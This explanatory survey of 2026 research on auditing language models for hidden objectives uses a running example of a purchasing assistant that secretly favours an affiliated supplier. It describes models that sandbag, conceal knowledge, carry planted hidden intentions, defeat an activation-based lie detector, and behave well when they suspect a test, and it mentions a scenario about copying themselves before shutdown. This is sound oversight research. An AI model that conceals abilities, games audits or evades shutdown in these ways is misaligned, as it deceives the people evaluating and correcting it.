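Police examiners sometimes use a *concealed information test*. They show a suspect a true detail of a crime, such as the murder weapon, among plausible alternatives, and measure whether the suspect's body reacts more strongly to the true detail. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts this test to language models that pretend not to know something.

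The model reads a multiple-choice question, and the method records its activations at the end of each option. Before that, the auditor needs some questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each of these, she takes the activations for the right option and subtracts the average for the wrong ones. Averaging the differences over all the questions gives a direction, w, that is associated with being the right answer. On a new question, option j gets the score

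r(j) = w · x(j)

where x(j) is the list of activations for that option. The option with the highest score is the one the model seems to recognise as correct, whatever it answers.

Dingeto told eight models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer. The method recovered the correct answer 70–87% of the time. On questions the models couldn't answer, it picked the right option 28–40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The method also worked on models trained to underperform, including two that other researchers had built. When Dingeto instead removed a model's knowledge of a subject, recognition of correct answers fell from 85% to 39%, about the level for questions the model had never been able to answer.

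The method therefore helps to distinguish a model that won't answer from one that can't, and self-explanations are so hard to interpret because the two are hard to tell apart. But the auditor needs access to activations and a list of candidate answers. To flag concealment without knowing the right answers, she also needs a copy of the model from before it was trained to conceal. The method also fails if someone has trained the model to defeat it. Dingeto built such a model, and recognition dropped to the level for unknown questions, although the model could still answer when prompted to.

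Decoys serve a different purpose from foils. A decoy should look as plausible as the true item to someone who doesn't know the answer, so that only knowledge produces a difference. The best foil for the purchasing assistant is a supplier that should have won, so that only the hidden objective can explain why it lost. The test also detects knowledge of facts, so an auditor would need to turn the assistant's preference into a factual question. The auditor could do this by asking which factor tips its recommendations and listing affiliation among decoys such as warranty length and office location. This would be a new use of the method, and it could work only if the assistant has some internal knowledge of its own favouritism. The experiments on self-reports give reason to doubt that it does.

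Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, contrasts two hypotheses about the model. A *base model* is a language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Amram gives it the suspect model's answers twice, first after a description of an assistant with a particular hidden intention, then after a neutral description, and computes

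log P(answer | hidden intention) − log P(answer | neutral)

A positive result means the answer is more likely if the assistant has that intention. One answer reveals little, so Amram adds up the results for 30 answers.

In the main test, some answers came from a model that had been secretly told it wanted to harm the user but should behave helpfully. Amram removed every answer that revealed this intent. Success was measured as the chance that the method gives a higher score to a set of answers from the secretly harmful model than to a set from an ordinary one, so guessing would achieve 0.5. The base model achieved 0.94. GPT-4.1, when simply asked which assistant had written each answer, achieved 0.48, and the model that had written the answers achieved 0.36.

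This method takes the outcomes as given and compares two possible causes, whereas a why-question compares two outcomes to find a cause. The purchasing auditor could use the method on the assistant's written recommendations without access to its internals. But she would have to describe affiliation explicitly, because a vaguer description, of an assistant with some hidden intention, also matched answers from a model that had only been told to love owls. The intentions in these experiments came from instructions, not training, so it is not yet clear whether a trained preference would be detectable in the same way.

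### How realistic planted objectives are

The assistant might have learned its favouritism from years of purchasing records, mixed in with everything else it learned, whereas most planted objectives come from brief extra training on one theme. AuditBench acknowledges that such training changes a small, recognisable part of the model, which may make the benchmark's models easier to audit than naturally misaligned ones.

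In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting matters. They used seven training methods to give small models three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. For each habit, they adjusted the training until the models showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the habits from the models' activations. In one test, they used another model trained to describe activations in words.

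With that tool, they identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average. The average was 10.8% when they mixed the habit into one of the original stages of training, which is more realistic, and 16.3% for models that learned it by imitating another planted model's answers. The rankings of the other training methods changed from one habit to the next, so no simple correction would turn a score on planted models into an estimate for natural ones. The best results usually required comparing the model with a reference model, and many real systems have no suitable one.

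Planting can also make an audit artificially hard. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the Pando models and found that the training had damaged their general abilities. One, trained to answer only yes or no, gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. An auditor who asked such a model "why A rather than B?" would learn nothing about concealment, because the training had left it unable to explain anything. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method, one tool for reading activations improved most on the models that recovered the most ability.

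According to *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), every planted model involves a trade-off between how reliably it shows the behaviour and how plausibly ordinary training would have produced it. This trade-off may be unavoidable. Most researchers have favoured reliability, perhaps because it gives clearer scores.

The concealment is unrealistic too. AuditBench's models avoid confessing because they were trained on attempts to extract confessions. Prasanna and colleagues note that no model with a planted objective yet evades audits reliably through strategy, such as recognising a test and behaving well until it ends. AuditBench's success rates therefore don't measure the chance of catching a model that does this. But if an investigator fails on AuditBench's hardest models, there is little reason to trust it with a more capable one.

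### When the model suspects a test

The purchasing auditor's best questions look artificial because few real orders involve identical offers from two suppliers with different owners, and fewer still come in a series where one price drops slightly each time. An assistant that recognises this pattern may choose impartially during the test.

Current models often notice that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one leading model because it so often mentioned being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a comparison in which 95% of automated audits looked less realistic than matching conversations from actual use. Its own method, which repeatedly criticises and rewrites the auditor's messages, raised the share of Claude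 Sonnet 4.6 audits judged more realistic than real use from 10% to 26%. A share of 50% would mean that nobody could tell the two apart.

It is less clear how much suspicion changes behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which suppressing a model's awareness of being tested made it misbehave more, which suggests its good behaviour had partly depended on that awareness. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, which may explain why the results differ.

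Suspicion of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it detects that its actions will have no consequences. If the purchasing assistant chooses an expensive affiliate because it detects that the order is invented, that choice may be weak evidence of how it would handle real orders.

When the assistant suspects a test, a matched pair cancels any effect that suspicion has equally on both offers, such as more careful reasoning about price. But if suspicion makes the assistant stop favouring the affiliated supplier, the pair can't correct for this, because favouritism is the difference it is meant to measure. Suppose the assistant normally picks the affiliated supplier in 95% of matched pairs, but in only 50% when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 80% of the auditor's trials.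 The auditor will then measure a rate of 59% and may conclude that the bias is slight.

Some developers discard trials in which the model seems suspicious. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running 320 automated audits per model and dropping those in which a judge found signs that the model knew it was being tested. In the purchasing example, if the assistant revealed its suspicion half the time, dropping those trials would raise the auditor's measurement only from 59% to 65%, because the trials in which it was suspicious but didn't show it would still outnumber the unsuspecting ones by two to one.

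The same report shows that a model can score well because it missed a relevant fact. Several models got a perfect score on a scenario in which they could copy themselves elsewhere before a shutdown. They had not noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work, so they never considered copying themselves. The purchasing auditor could be misled in the same way if she hid the supplier's ownership in a long attachment to make her test look natural, because an assistant that overlooked the attachment would seem impartial. She should also check that the assistant can say who owns each supplier, but only after it has made its recommendation, since asking earlier could reveal what the test is about.
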